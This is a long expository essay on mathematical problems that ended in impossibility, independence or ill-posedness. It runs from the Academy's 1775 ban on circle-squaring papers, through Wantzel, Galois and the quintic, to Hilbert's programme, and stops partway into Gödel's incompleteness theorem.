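# Hard problems that turned out to be impossible, independent, badly posed or based on a false premise

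## How a hard problem can end without the answer people sought

Some well-known problems in mathematics and science have ended without the answer people sought. Mathematicians proved that some could not be solved with the tools allowed. Other questions could not be settled from the accepted assumptions, were too vague to have an answer, or rested on a belief about the world that scientists later gave up. People often suspected such an ending long before they could show it, and sometimes they acted on the suspicion.

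On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences voted to stop receiving and examining papers on squaring the circle. The task is to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle, in finitely many steps, using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, counts more than three hundred such papers sent to the Academy for approval since 1686. The one that prompted the vote came from la Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, whose earlier attempt the Academy had severely criticised in 1772. He claimed that π, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, was exactly 256/81, or about 3.16, using his own definition of the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it.

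The resolution in the minutes covers only squaring the circle. Demours's *Table générale des matières*, the index to the Academy's volumes for 1771 to 1780, describes a wider resolution that also covers doubling the cube (constructing the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given one) and trisecting the angle (dividing any given angle into three equal parts), two other problems inherited from the Greeks. The same entry lists the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, which would run for ever without a supply of energy.

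The Academy's judgement was sound, but in 1775 nobody had proved any of the four impossible. Pierre Wantzel did so for doubling the cube and trisecting the angle in 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann did so for squaring the circle in 1882. The conservation of energy, the physical law that rules out perpetual motion, dates from the 1840s.

The Academy published several reasons for its decision, but only the first bears on whether the square can be constructed. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had each offered a proof that the "indefinite" quadrature of the circle is impossible. The other reasons were practical. The members said "more than 70 years" of experience had taught them that criticising false solutions was useless, because the circle-squarers would not give up. They also wanted to end a popular rumour that governments had promised large rewards for squaring the circle. Finally, some circle-squarers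 had ruined their families, and the members considered a public declaration necessary on humane grounds. Jacob thinks this last point is overstated, since about ten of the 150 or so authors she identified behaved unreasonably in defence of their work.

Indefinite quadrature means a general rule that gives the area of any slice of a circle from the length of its chord. Definite quadrature means finding the area of the whole circle, which is what the circle-squarers wanted. The Academy supposed that if indefinite quadrature was impossible, definite quadrature was too. This does not follow, because a particular case can be solvable even when no general method exists. For example, no ruler-and-compass method trisects every angle, but a right angle can be trisected. Mathematicians had by then been arguing about both versions for a century, and Gregory's attempt at a proof for the circle was faulty.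 *17th century arguments for the impossibility of the indefinite and the definite circle quadrature* (Lützen, 2014) covers this debate. Johann Heinrich Lambert had proved in the 1760s that π is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two whole numbers. According to Jacob, his result attracted little notice. It would not have been enough to prove definite quadrature impossible anyway, since a compass and ruler can construct many irrational lengths, such as the diagonal of a unit square.

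The Academy had a partial argument that the quadrature was impossible and a long record of failed attempts. Its members had reached that conclusion much earlier. In 1701 its published proceedings already included the remark that geometers would long since have unanimously declared the quadrature impossible if they had been willing to rely on strong likelihood without absolute proof. Over the next 74 years, papers on the problem accumulated much faster than the mathematics advanced.

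To stop reading, the Academy needed only to believe that the next paper would almost certainly be wrong, and three hundred bad papers were good grounds for believing it. They were much weaker evidence that the problem was impossible, because most of the people who wrote them could not have solved it even if a solution had existed. Jacob finds that quadrature was mainly an occupation of scholars until the end of the seventeenth century, whereas in the eighteenth century people from every level of society wrote about it. The older failures, though fewer, were therefore stronger evidence of impossibility.

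### Five endings

Describing how such a problem can end requires a few terms from logic. An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof as a starting point, such as that one can draw a straight line between any two points. A proof is a finite chain of steps, each of which follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or a machine can carry out without judgement or luck and that ends in an answer.

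With these in hand, five endings come apart:

- A goal is impossible with the permitted means when someone has an impossibility proof for it, a proof that no method of a stated kind can achieve it. Squaring the circle with compass and unmarked ruler is the standard example.
- A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that this holds for the question whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution.
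- A statement is independent of a set of axioms when nobody can either prove it or refute it from them. The continuum hypothesis, which denies that any infinite set is intermediate in size between the set of counting numbers and the set of real numbers, is independent of the usual axioms of set theory.
- A question is ill-posed when it is too vague or faulty, as stated, to have a definite answer. One problem on a famous list from 1900, about geometries in which the straight line is the shortest path between two points, now carries the label "Too vague" in the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026).
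- A question is dissolved when it lapses because a better theory rejects something it presupposed. Chemists once asked how much phlogiston weighs, phlogiston being a substance they thought burning bodies gave off, and they stopped asking once they understood burning as combination with oxygen.

Impossibility, undecidability and independence are all proved under specific conditions, which matter as much as the conclusion. If the conditions change, the problem may become solvable. For instance, a geometer can trisect any angle if the ruler has two marks on it, and a set theorist who adopts a further axiom may be able to settle the continuum hypothesis. Undecidability leaves less to change because it already covers every algorithm. Mathematicians usually narrow the problem instead, and they still look for algorithms that handle smaller classes of equations.

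Ill-posed and dissolved questions have no comparable proof of their status. Calling a question too vague is a judgment, and someone may later find a precise version of it. A dissolved question stays dissolved as long as the theory that displaced it holds up.

Two other outcomes resemble these five endings but are distinct from them. One is the refutation of a conjecture. In 1900 Max Dehn took up the question of whether any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, can be cut into finitely many pieces that reassemble into any other polyhedron of the same volume, and he found a counterexample. Such a refutation is a negative resolution, meaning that the question is settled but the answer is "no" or "it cannot be done". It is not one of the five endings, because a yes-or-no question received a plain answer. A refutation can also come late. For some eighty years mathematicians believed that Josip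 Plemelj had proved in 1908 that certain systems of differential equations always exist, until Andrei Bolibrukh produced a counterexample around 1990.

A proof that something is impossible can be the answer people sought. Fermat's last theorem states that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any whole number n greater than 2. Generations of number theorists tried to prove this, so its proof in the 1990s was an ordinary success.

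A problem can also turn out to be solvable but very hard. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales first proved it in 1998, and the Simons Foundation notes that fully verifying the proof took about two decades more. Before 1998, the conjecture's situation looked much like that of squaring the circle in 1775, which had by then gone unsolved for more than two thousand years. The time a problem has gone unsolved does not by itself show whether it is impossible or only very hard.

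### Whether a proof of impossibility is a solution

In 1745 a circle-squarer named Tondu de Nangis applied to the Academy for the reward he believed it was offering. His paper is now lost, but according to the academician who reported on it, he thought he had earned the reward by proving either that his quadrature was correct or that squaring the circle was absolutely impossible. His mathematics was presumably worthless, but the principle that an impossibility proof also settles a problem became respectable. Its best-known defender was David Hilbert, the German mathematician who presented a list of 23 problems in connection with a lecture at the Paris congress of 1900.

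In his lecture *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) observed that people sometimes look for a solution "under insufficient hypotheses or in an incorrect sense" and fail for that reason. The task then becomes proving that no solution exists under those hypotheses or in that sense. Hilbert gave three old examples: squaring the circle, solving equations of the fifth degree by taking roots, and proving Euclid's axiom of parallels from the other axioms. He held that all three had finally received "fully satisfactory and rigorous solutions", although in a different sense than people had first intended. Mathematicians had shown that the axiom of parallels is independent of the other axioms, so Hilbert was already willing in 1900 to call at least one independence result a solution.

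Such cases convinced Hilbert that it must be possible to settle every definite mathematical problem exactly, either by answering it or by proving that a solution is impossible. He conceded that nobody had proved this, but maintained that every mathematician believed it. He wondered whether it also held outside mathematics and offered perpetual motion as a parallel, because physicists had learned more by asking what must be true of nature if no such machine can exist. In *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, Smith records that Hilbert still insisted in 1930 that every mathematical problem is solvable.

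That conviction covers only "definite" problems, which excludes ill-posed questions and, by the Simons Foundation's assessment, would exclude one of Hilbert's own 23. The comparison with physics is also looser than he made it sound. The impossibility of squaring the circle follows from the axioms and a definition of what compass and ruler can do, so no later observation can disturb it. The case against perpetual motion depends on a law of nature, and people believe laws of nature because of measurements. Both conclusions may deserve great confidence, but for different reasons, and they could turn out to be wrong in different ways.

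Any tally of how often problems end badly depends on whether a proof of impossibility counts as a solution, as it did for Hilbert. The tenth problem on his list asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Matiyasevich proved that no such procedure exists, and the Simons Foundation marks the problem "Resolved". That is correct by Hilbert's standard, but anyone who needed the procedure will never have it. The problem would therefore be left out of a tally of unsettled questions but included in a tally of cases in which people did not get what they asked for. The continuum hypothesis is harder to classify, because Hilbert presented it as a plausible theorem that needed a proof, and the Foundation gives its status as "It's complicated".

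Both ways of counting are valid, but they serve different purposes. Hilbert's standard suits a historian of mathematics better than someone deciding whether to put years into a problem. For that decision, the more useful figure is the share of cases in which the people who did the work got what they were after.

### What evidence can do before there is a proof

The Academy's members had to decide in 1775 with the evidence they had. The usual way to describe such a position is to start with a prior probability, a person's degree of belief in a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, and ask how far that evidence should shift it. Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent that a certain construction is impossible, and that a century of competent work would have an 80 per cent chance of finding the construction if it existed. A century of failure should then raise the probability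 of impossibility to about 83 per cent. If the work was so poor, or the problem so hard, that the chance of success was only 10 per cent, the same failure should raise it to about 53 per cent. Failure is stronger evidence of impossibility when the attempts would probably have succeeded if the construction existed, so a few failed attempts by able geometers could outweigh three hundred papers from amateurs.

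Besides failed attempts, people have cited formal proofs, physical laws, series of experiments, theorems about the physical world and expert agreement as evidence that something is impossible, and some of those claims later turned out to be wrong. This has practical importance for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend, because some researchers argue that it cannot be solved, or that nobody has yet stated it well enough for a solution to be possible. Judging these arguments requires some idea of how similar ones have fared in other fields, and of how much each kind of evidence should count towards concluding that a problem cannot be solved.

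## Ruler-and-compass constructions and the quintic equation

To prove that something cannot be done, a mathematician has to exclude infinitely many methods, including ones that nobody has thought of. This is usually done by finding a property that every result of the permitted methods must have, and then showing that the desired result lacks it. The Greeks had a few impossibility proofs. Lützen (2019), in *The history of mathematical impossibility*, cites the Pythagorean proof that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Showing that a construction does not exist was harder than showing that such a unit does not, because Greek geometry lacked a way to survey all possible constructions at once, which algebra eventually provided.

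### What a ruler and compass can produce

A ruler-and-compass construction starts with two points a distance 1 apart. The geometer may draw the straight line through any two existing points, or the circle centred on one and passing through another. New points appear only where these lines and circles meet, and the construction must end after finitely many steps. Under these rules, doubling the cube means constructing a length of ∛2, and squaring the circle means constructing a length of √π.

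Giving the two starting points the coordinates (0, 0) and (1, 0) turns the drawing into algebra. Every line then has an equation of the form ax + by + c = 0, and every circle has one of the form x² + y² + dx + ey + f = 0. Finding where two lines cross takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Substituting a line's equation into a circle's gives a quadratic equation, so finding where they cross may also take a square root. Subtracting one circle's equation from another's removes the squared terms and leaves the equation of a line, so finding where two circles cross reduces to the case of a line and a circle. For example, the two circles centred on the starting points, each passing through the other point, cross at (1/2, √3/2) and (1/2, −√3/2).

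A ruler and compass can therefore produce square roots, and square roots of expressions that already contain square roots, but no step produces a cube root directly. This does not yet prove that ∛2 is impossible to construct, since it might equal some complicated expression with nested square roots. Leinster's *Galois Theory* (2024) explains how to rule this out by measuring the size of the number systems involved.

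A field is a set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) without leaving the set. The rational numbers, or ratios of whole numbers, form a field. Adding √2 to them gives a larger field, whose members are the numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. Two rational numbers specify each member, so this field has degree 2. Adding √3 as well gives the numbers a + b√2 + c√3 + d√6, and the degree rises to 4. Each new square root doubles the degree, unless the root was already in the field. So after any number of construction steps, all the coordinates on the page lie in a field whose degree is a power of 2.

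A number also has a degree, which is the lowest degree of any polynomial equation with rational coefficients that it satisfies. This equals the degree of the smallest field containing the number. When one field contains another, the degree of the larger is a whole-number multiple of the degree of the smaller. The degree of a constructible number therefore divides a power of 2, so it is also a power of 2.

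Doubling the cube requires constructing ∛2, a solution of x³ = 2. If x³ − 2 split into factors with rational coefficients, one of them would have degree 1, and the equation would have a rational solution p/q in lowest terms. Then p³ = 2q³, so p is even. Writing p = 2r gives q³ = 4r³, so q is also even, contradicting the choice of p/q in lowest terms. Hence x³ − 2 does not factor over the rationals, ∛2 has degree 3, and it cannot be constructed with ruler and compass.

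A single angle that cannot be trisected is enough to rule out a general method, and 60 degrees is such an angle. It can be constructed by drawing an equilateral triangle, and trisecting it would give the length x = cos 20°. Setting θ = 20° in the identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ gives 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and substituting y = 2x simplifies this to y³ − 3y − 1 = 0. A rational solution of such an equation has to be a whole number that divides the last term, so the only candidates are 1 and −1. Neither works, so the degree of x is again 3.

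Pierre Wantzel published both results in 1837, while still an engineering student in Paris. In *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, Lützen (2009) reconstructs his argument line by line. Wantzel worked with equations instead of fields. He wrote a construction as a chain of n quadratic equations, each with coefficients that depend on the solutions of the earlier ones, then eliminated the intermediate solutions one at a time to get a single equation of degree 2ⁿ. The hard part was to show that this equation does not factor if the chain is as short as possible. He proved that any polynomial sharing one root with his must share all of them, and concluded that his did not factor. This does not follow, because a polynomial and its square have the same roots.

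A short argument fills the gap in Wantzel's proof. If his polynomial is the r-th power of a simpler one, then r times the simpler polynomial's degree equals 2ⁿ, so that degree is also a power of 2. The Danish mathematician Julius Petersen supplied this step in the 1870s. By then, the theorem's only published proof had been incomplete for more than thirty years. Nobody seems to have noticed the gap in Wantzel's paper until Robin Hartshorne pointed it out in 2000.

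### The 17-sided polygon

In 1796 Carl Friedrich Gauss, aged eighteen, used the same algebra to show how to construct a regular polygon with 17 sides. The result was unexpected. In more than two thousand years of work, geometers had constructed regular polygons with 3 and 5 sides, and others derived from them, but none with a larger prime number of sides.

To see why 17 works, we can treat points of the plane as complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. We place the corners of the polygon on a circle of radius 1 around zero, with one corner at 1. If the number of sides is a prime p, the other corners satisfy an equation of degree p − 1 that does not factor. For 17 sides the degree is 16, which is a power of 2. A regular polygon with 7 sides is impossible to construct because the degree is 6, which is not a power of 2.

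A degree of 16 allows a construction but doesn't show how to do it. Gauss found one by sorting the sixteen remaining corners into groups. These corners, treated as complex numbers, add up to −1. He divided them into two groups of eight whose sums have a product of −4, so the two sums are the solutions of x² + x − 4 = 0, namely (−1 ± √17)/2. He split each group of eight into two groups of four in the same way, then into pairs, then into single corners. Each split requires solving one quadratic equation, which can be done with a ruler and compass.

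Gauss went on to show that the method works whenever the number of sides is a power of 2, or a power of 2 multiplied by one or more distinct primes of the form 2^(2^k) + 1. The only known primes of this form are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537 (Mainik 2026, *Theorem of Wantzel*). No number of this form is prime for k from 5 to 32, although Pierre de Fermat believed that they all were. Gauss also asserted that no other regular polygon is constructible, which Wantzel proved in his 1837 paper.

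Before 1796, past failures gave no good reason to treat the regular 7-sided polygon differently from the 17-sided one, except that more people had probably tried to construct the 7-sided one. The 7-sided polygon is impossible to construct with ruler and compass, while constructing the 17-sided one required a technique that earlier geometers did not have.

### Why the circle took longer

Squaring the circle required a different proof. If √π were constructible, it would satisfy a polynomial equation with rational coefficients, and so would π. Numbers that satisfy such an equation are called algebraic, and all others are transcendental. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is transcendental, so √π is not constructible. He extended the method Charles Hermite had used in 1873 to prove that e (about 2.718) is transcendental, and showed that e raised to any nonzero algebraic power is transcendental.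 By Euler's formula, e raised to the power iπ equals −1, which is algebraic, so iπ must be transcendental. Since i is algebraic and the product of two algebraic numbers is algebraic, π must be transcendental.

Lindemann's theorem rules out far more than squaring the circle with ruler and compass. A ruler and compass cannot construct ∛2 because it has the wrong degree, but other instruments might. Since π is not algebraic, it has no degree, and no instrument that produces only algebraic numbers can square the circle.

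### The equation of the fifth degree

Algebra had a similar question, with arithmetic and root extraction in place of the ruler and compass. A solution in radicals expresses the unknown in terms of the coefficients, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots of any degree. The quadratic formula is an example. In the sixteenth century, Scipione del Ferro and Niccolò Tartaglia found a solution in radicals for equations of degree 3, and Lodovico Ferrari found one for degree 4. The cubic formula is named after Gerolamo Cardano, who published it after promising Tartaglia that he would not, according to *A Brief History of Algebra with a Focus on the Distributive Law* (2018).

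A trick reduces the cubic to a quadratic. A shift of the variable brings any cubic into the form x³ + px + q = 0. Substituting x = u + v, with u and v chosen so that 3uv = −p, gives u³ + v³ = −q. The sum and product of u³ and v³ are then known, so u³ and v³ are the solutions of the quadratic t² + qt − p³/27 = 0. One square root gives u³ and v³, and cube roots give u and v.

Joseph-Louis Lagrange explained in 1770–71 why such tricks succeed. The three solutions of a cubic can be ordered in six ways, but the quantity u³, written in terms of the solutions, takes only two values as the order changes, so it satisfies a quadratic. The four solutions of a quartic can be ordered in 24 ways, but x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ takes only three values, so it satisfies a cubic. In degree 5 the corresponding procedure leads to an equation of degree 6, which is harder than the original.

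Historians differ on how Lagrange interpreted this. *Galoisian Galois Theory* (2022) says he knew he was close to an impossibility proof. Lützen finds that Lagrange accepted that the quintic might be unsolvable, but hoped his methods would help others solve it and never suggested using them to prove that it couldn't be solved. Lützen's reading is more persuasive because he ties it to particular passages in Lagrange's memoir.

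Paolo Ruffini attempted the proof in 1799. He assumed that every root extracted on the way to a solution is an arithmetical combination of the equation's five solutions and roots of 1, but he could not justify this. Niels Henrik Abel supplied the missing step in a short proof printed at his own expense in 1824, and he published a longer version in 1826. *Abel-Ruffini's Theorem* (2020) calls the 1824 proof the first complete one, whereas *Galoisian Galois Theory* finds gaps in the 1826 paper. *A short elementary proof of the insolvability of the equation* (2015) holds that neither Ruffini nor Abel even had a precise statement of the theorem by modern standards. These verdicts differ mainly in the standard of rigour they apply to work from the 1820s.

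Abel showed that no single formula solves all quintics, but his result left open whether each quintic had a formula of its own.

### Galois's test

Around 1830 Évariste Galois found a test for whether a given polynomial equation can be solved by radicals. It uses rearrangements of the equation's solutions. For example, the equation x⁴ + x³ + x² + x + 1 = 0 has four solutions, ω, ω², ω³ and ω⁴. The second is the square of the first. Swapping only those two breaks this relation, because ω is not the square of ω². Replacing every solution by its square preserves it, along with every other polynomial relation between the solutions that has rational coefficients. The rearrangements that preserve all these relations form the equation's Galois group. In this example, the group contains 4 of the 24 possible rearrangements.

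Whether an equation has a solution in radicals depends on how far the members of its group fail to commute, that is, how much the order of applying them matters. The commutator of two rearrangements a and b is the combined move of undoing b, undoing a, doing b and then doing a. It returns everything to its starting place exactly when the order of a and b makes no difference. A group is solvable if a finite chain of groups leads from it down to the group whose only member leaves everything in place, where each group in the chain lies inside the previous one and contains all of the previous one's commutators.

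Galois proved that an equation has a solution in radicals exactly when its group is solvable. For an impossibility proof one needs only half of this, namely that a formula in radicals forces the group to be solvable:

1. Suppose a formula exists, and begin with only the rational numbers known. Add the roots of 1 that the formula requires, and then add each root in the order in which the formula extracts it. As more numbers become known, fewer rearrangements are compatible with them.
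2. Suppose the newest number is r, an n-th root of a known number. The rearrangements of the solutions carry over to r, and all they can do is replace it by another n-th root of the same number, which means multiplying it by an n-th root of 1.
3. Two multiplications give the same result in either order, so every commutator leaves r unchanged. All the commutators from the previous stage are therefore still allowed after r becomes known. The same holds when the new number is a root of 1, because the rearrangements then only raise it to various powers.
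4. At the end all the solutions are known, and no rearrangement is left except the one that moves nothing. The groups from the successive stages form exactly the chain that the definition asks for.

When every rearrangement of the solutions is allowed, the chain for degree 3 has groups with 6, 3 and 1 members. The first reduction corresponds to the square root in Cardano's formula and the second to the cube roots. For degree 4 the sizes are 24, 12, 4 and 1.

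In degree 5 the chain never reaches the group of size 1, because its sizes run 120, 60, 60 and so on without end. To see why, number the solutions 1 to 5. Let a send 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1, and let b send 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 1. Undoing b, undoing a, doing b and then doing a sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and leaves 4 and 5 fixed. This rotation of three solutions is therefore a commutator of two other such rotations, and renumbering the solutions shows the same for every rotation of three. So if a group in the chain contains all these rotations, the next group does too. The first group contains them all, so every later group does as well. The construction needs at least five solutions because it uses two rotations of three that share only one solution.

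The remaining step is to find an equation whose group contains all 120 rearrangements. *Unsolvability of the Quintic* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0, and the proof Leinster gives for a similar equation also works for this one.

The polynomial does not factor, by a criterion due to Gotthold Eisenstein. The criterion applies when the leading coefficient is 1 and some prime divides all the other coefficients, but its square does not divide the constant term. Here the prime is 2. Since the polynomial does not factor and its degree, 5, is prime, the group contains a rearrangement that moves all five solutions in a single cycle.

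The polynomial has exactly three real solutions. It equals −22 at x = −2, 2 at x = 0, −1 at x = 1 and 26 at x = 2, so it crosses zero at least three times. Its slope, 5x⁴ − 4, is zero at only two real points, so it cannot cross more than three times. The other two solutions are complex conjugates, and reversing the sign of i swaps them while leaving the three real ones fixed. The group therefore contains a swap of just two solutions. Combining such a swap with a cycle of all five solutions produces every possible rearrangement, so the group has all 120 members and is not solvable.

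None of the five solutions of x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0 can be expressed in radicals. Some other quintics can be solved this way, such as Leinster's example (x − 123)⁵ + 456 = 0, where you take a fifth root and add 123.

Bernard and colleagues verified both Galois's theorem and this example with a computer program that checks every logical step. The Lean community's *Construction of an algebraic number that is not solvable by radicals* does the same for a quintic with a different program. The theorem is no longer in doubt, whatever gaps remained in the papers of Ruffini and Abel.

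### Belief before proof, and a proof that nobody read

*The Density of the Set of Trisectable Angles* (2011) traces the belief that trisection is impossible back to Euclid's time. Lützen finds that the great majority of mathematicians from Pappus, in late antiquity, onwards held this belief. The Greeks do not seem to have thought it needed a proof.

In 1637 René Descartes argued that doubling the cube and trisecting the angle are impossible with ruler and compass. He observed that both problems require finding two new points, and claimed that a circle, being equally curved everywhere, can fix only one. In 1754 the historian Jean-Étienne Montucla improved on this by arguing that a cubic equation has three solutions and that a geometric construction must produce all three as intersections of two curves, whereas lines and circles intersect at most twice.

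Descartes and Montucla both reached true conclusions by faulty reasoning. According to *Can the quadratrix truly square the circle?* (2024), Descartes had not fully appreciated that a construction can proceed in stages, with each circle building on the last. Montucla's argument has the same defect. For the regular polygon with 16 sides, the equation is 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1 = 0, which does not factor and has four solutions. His reasoning would therefore imply that the polygon cannot be constructed, although any geometer can draw it by halving angles. Nevertheless, Montucla wrote in his widely read history of mathematics in 1758 that doubling the cube had been proved impossible.

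Gauss added to the impression that the matter was closed. In his 1801 book, he claimed that regular polygons outside his list are not constructible, but left out the proof for lack of space. He mentioned the claim only to save others from wasted effort. The regular polygon with 9 sides is not on his list, and drawing it requires an angle of 40 degrees, a third of 120, so his claim implied that trisection is impossible in general.

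Wantzel's paper appeared in one of the two leading mathematical journals of its day but went almost unnoticed. Lützen found just one reference to the proof in the nineteenth-century literature on these problems, in Petersen's 1871 doctoral thesis, written in Danish. Felix Klein, who published his own version in 1895 and knew the history of his subject well, apparently had not heard of it. General histories of mathematics began to credit Wantzel only in the 1930s.

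Wantzel's proof was neglected partly because he was little known and died at 33, and probably also because some readers thought the result was old. The gap in the proof was not a factor, since nobody had noticed it. Lützen gives most weight to a third reason, which is that mathematicians of the 1830s generally took a problem to be a request for a construction. A proof that none exists meant they could stop looking, but they did not regard it as a piece of mathematics in its own right. Ruffini's work on the quintic had met with similar indifference. Abel proposed asking first whether a solution exists, so that "no" becomes a legitimate answer. For some decades, his followers were mostly younger mathematicians.

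Lützen's explanation fits the reception of Lindemann's theorem, which mathematicians celebrated at once in 1882, when attitudes had changed. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attitudes, because squaring the circle was also the most famous of the three problems, and by then few people thought that anyone had already proved it impossible. Whatever the reason, someone who relied on the standard histories would have believed in a proof some eighty years before one existed, and would not have heard of the real proof for most of a century after it appeared.

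### What other tools can do

Mathematicians have often solved problems proved impossible with one set of tools by allowing others. In *A History of Mathematical Impossibility*, Lützen treats these changes as a creative force in mathematics.

The trisection with two marks on the ruler goes back to Archimedes. Draw a circle centered on the corner O of the angle, with radius equal to the distance between the marks, and let the sides of the angle meet the circle at A and B. Extend the line AO past O and out of the circle. Slide the ruler until it passes through B with one mark, C, on the circle and the other mark, D, on the extended line. The angle at D is a third of the angle AOB. To check this, let α be the angle at D. Since CD and CO are equal, the angle COD is also α, so the angle OCB is 2α. Since OC and OB are equal, the angle OBC is also 2α, and the angle AOB is α + 2α = 3α. The Greek rules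 do not allow the sliding step, which has to meet two conditions at once.

Paper folding can also trisect an angle. The method starts with an angle of between 45 and 90 degrees at the bottom left corner of a square sheet, measured up from the bottom edge, and two horizontal creases, one at any convenient height and the other twice as high. The sheet is then folded so that the corner lands on the lower crease while the left end of the upper crease lands on the sloping side of the angle. A line from the corner to the place where it landed cuts off exactly one third of the angle. *Trisections and Totally Real Origami* attributes the method to Abe. It works because a fold that puts two given points onto two given lines solves a cubic equation. *Exact certification of the coordinate fields of the triangle-free Exoo-Ismailescu unit-distance graphs* (2026) notes that a single fold solves 8x³ − 6x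 − 1 = 0, the equation that ruler and compass cannot solve.

According to *Origami constructions* (2007), folding can construct exactly the numbers whose associated field has a degree of the form 2^r·3^s. These include ∛2 and the numbers needed for the regular polygon with 7 sides, but not those for the one with 11, where the degree is 10. Neither folding nor a marked ruler can square the circle, since both produce only algebraic numbers. Leinster's passing remark that a marked ruler solves all three Greek problems is therefore a slip. The Greeks squared the circle using the quadratrix, a curve that cannot be drawn with ruler and compass.

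The rules also require an exact answer in finitely many steps. Relaxing this requirement makes it possible to trisect an angle even with ruler and compass, because one third equals 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, and repeated halving produces each of these fractions of the angle. For a 60-degree angle, adding the first five gives an angle within 0.02 degrees of 20.

Approximation works just as well for the quintic, so Galois's theorem doesn't hinder an engineer who needs a numerical solution. Isaac Newton's method improves a guess by following the curve's tangent at that point to where it crosses zero. Starting from 0.5, two rounds give 0.5085 as a solution of x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0. The other real solutions are about 1.2436 and −1.5185. Leinster points out that computing a solution to a hundred decimal places is probably about as much work for a quintic that can't be solved by radicals as it is for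 a fifth root.

Exact solutions also exist if one allows functions beyond radicals. Algebraists can use radicals to reduce every quintic to the form x⁵ + x = a, so one extra operation, defined as solving that equation, is enough to solve them all. In 1858 Hermite solved the general quintic with elliptic functions, which had grown out of attempts to measure the arc of an ellipse.

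## Hilbert's programme, Gödel's theorems and the decision problem

The impossibility proofs for trisection and the quintic each concern one set of tools, and mathematicians solved both problems by allowing other tools. Around 1900 Hilbert asked whether all the accepted methods of mathematical proof, taken together, could settle every mathematical question without ever leading to a contradiction, and he was sure they could.

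In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told a congress of German scientists that science has limits it will never pass, which he expressed as *ignorabimus*, Latin for "we shall not know". Hilbert was answering him when he declared in his Paris lecture that "in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*". *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (Glasman, 2026) presents much of Hilbert's work on the foundations of mathematics as a defence against such doubts.

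### What Hilbert wanted

The second problem on Hilbert's list asks for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic, by which he meant the axioms for the real numbers, never lead to a contradiction. Coordinates turn any contradiction in geometry into one in arithmetic, so geometry is consistent if arithmetic is. There was no simpler theory to which arithmetic could be reduced in the same way, so Hilbert asked for a direct proof. The problem soon became urgent, when Bertrand Russell pointed out that the set theory of the day was contradictory, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly when it is not. By the usual rules of logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a system that contains one is worthless.

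In the 1920s the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer and his followers rejected much of the standard reasoning about infinite sets. Hilbert replied with a plan now called Hilbert's programme. Mathematicians would first write all of mathematics as a formal system, in which formulas are strings of signs and fixed rules produce new strings from old ones. A proof then becomes a finite arrangement of signs, even if its subject is infinite. Mathematicians would then show, by reasoning about the signs alone, that no proof ends in 0 = 1. For this second stage Hilbert allowed only "finitary" methods, which calculate explicitly with concrete objects such as rows of strokes and never treat an infinite collection as a finished whole.

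A consistency proof would also have justified using infinite sets to prove certain statements about whole numbers, as Freund (2019) explains in *Provability of Consistency*. Suppose someone uses infinite sets to prove that every whole number has some property that calculation can check, such as being a sum of four squares. If this were false, some number would be a counterexample, and a calculation would prove it. The system would then contain both a proof and a refutation of the same statement. If the system is consistent, every such theorem is therefore true, and mathematicians could use infinite sets to prove it without having to believe in them.

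Hilbert also hoped that the axioms would be complete, meaning that every statement in the system's language has either a proof or a refutation, and he wanted an algorithm for logic itself. In their 1928 textbook, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, for first-order logic. The formulas of this logic combine "and", "or", "not", "if", "for every" and "there is" with letters that stand for unspecified properties and relations. A formula is valid if it is true whatever the letters mean. "If someone loves everyone, then everyone has someone who loves them" is valid, but the converse is not. The problem is to find an algorithm that determines whether any given formula is valid. A theorem follows from a finite list of axioms exactly when "if the axioms, then the theorem" is valid, so such an algorithm would have turned much of mathematics into calculation.

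Success seemed close in 1928, when Hilbert told an international congress that Ackermann and John von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hilbert's Program*). He thought the proof for analysis, the theory of real numbers and functions, lacked only one elementary theorem. Von Neumann later found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure. On 8 September 1930, in Königsberg, Hilbert again attacked the *ignorabimus* in a speech that ended, "We must know, We will know" (translated by Smith, *Hilbert's 1930 Radio Address*, 2004). The day before, in the same city, the 24-year-old Kurt Gödel had announced that axiom systems of the kind Hilbert wanted are incomplete.

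### The first incompleteness theorem

Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*, worked with a version of the system in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had derived arithmetic from logic. His first step was to turn formulas into numbers. He gave each sign a number. A string whose signs have the numbers n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on then gets the number 2^n₁ × 3^n₂ × 5^n₃ and so on, using the primes in order. If the sign 0 has the number 1 and the sign = has the number 5, the formula 0 = 0 gets the number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, so factorising the number recovers the formula. A proof, which is a series of formulas, gets a number by the same method.

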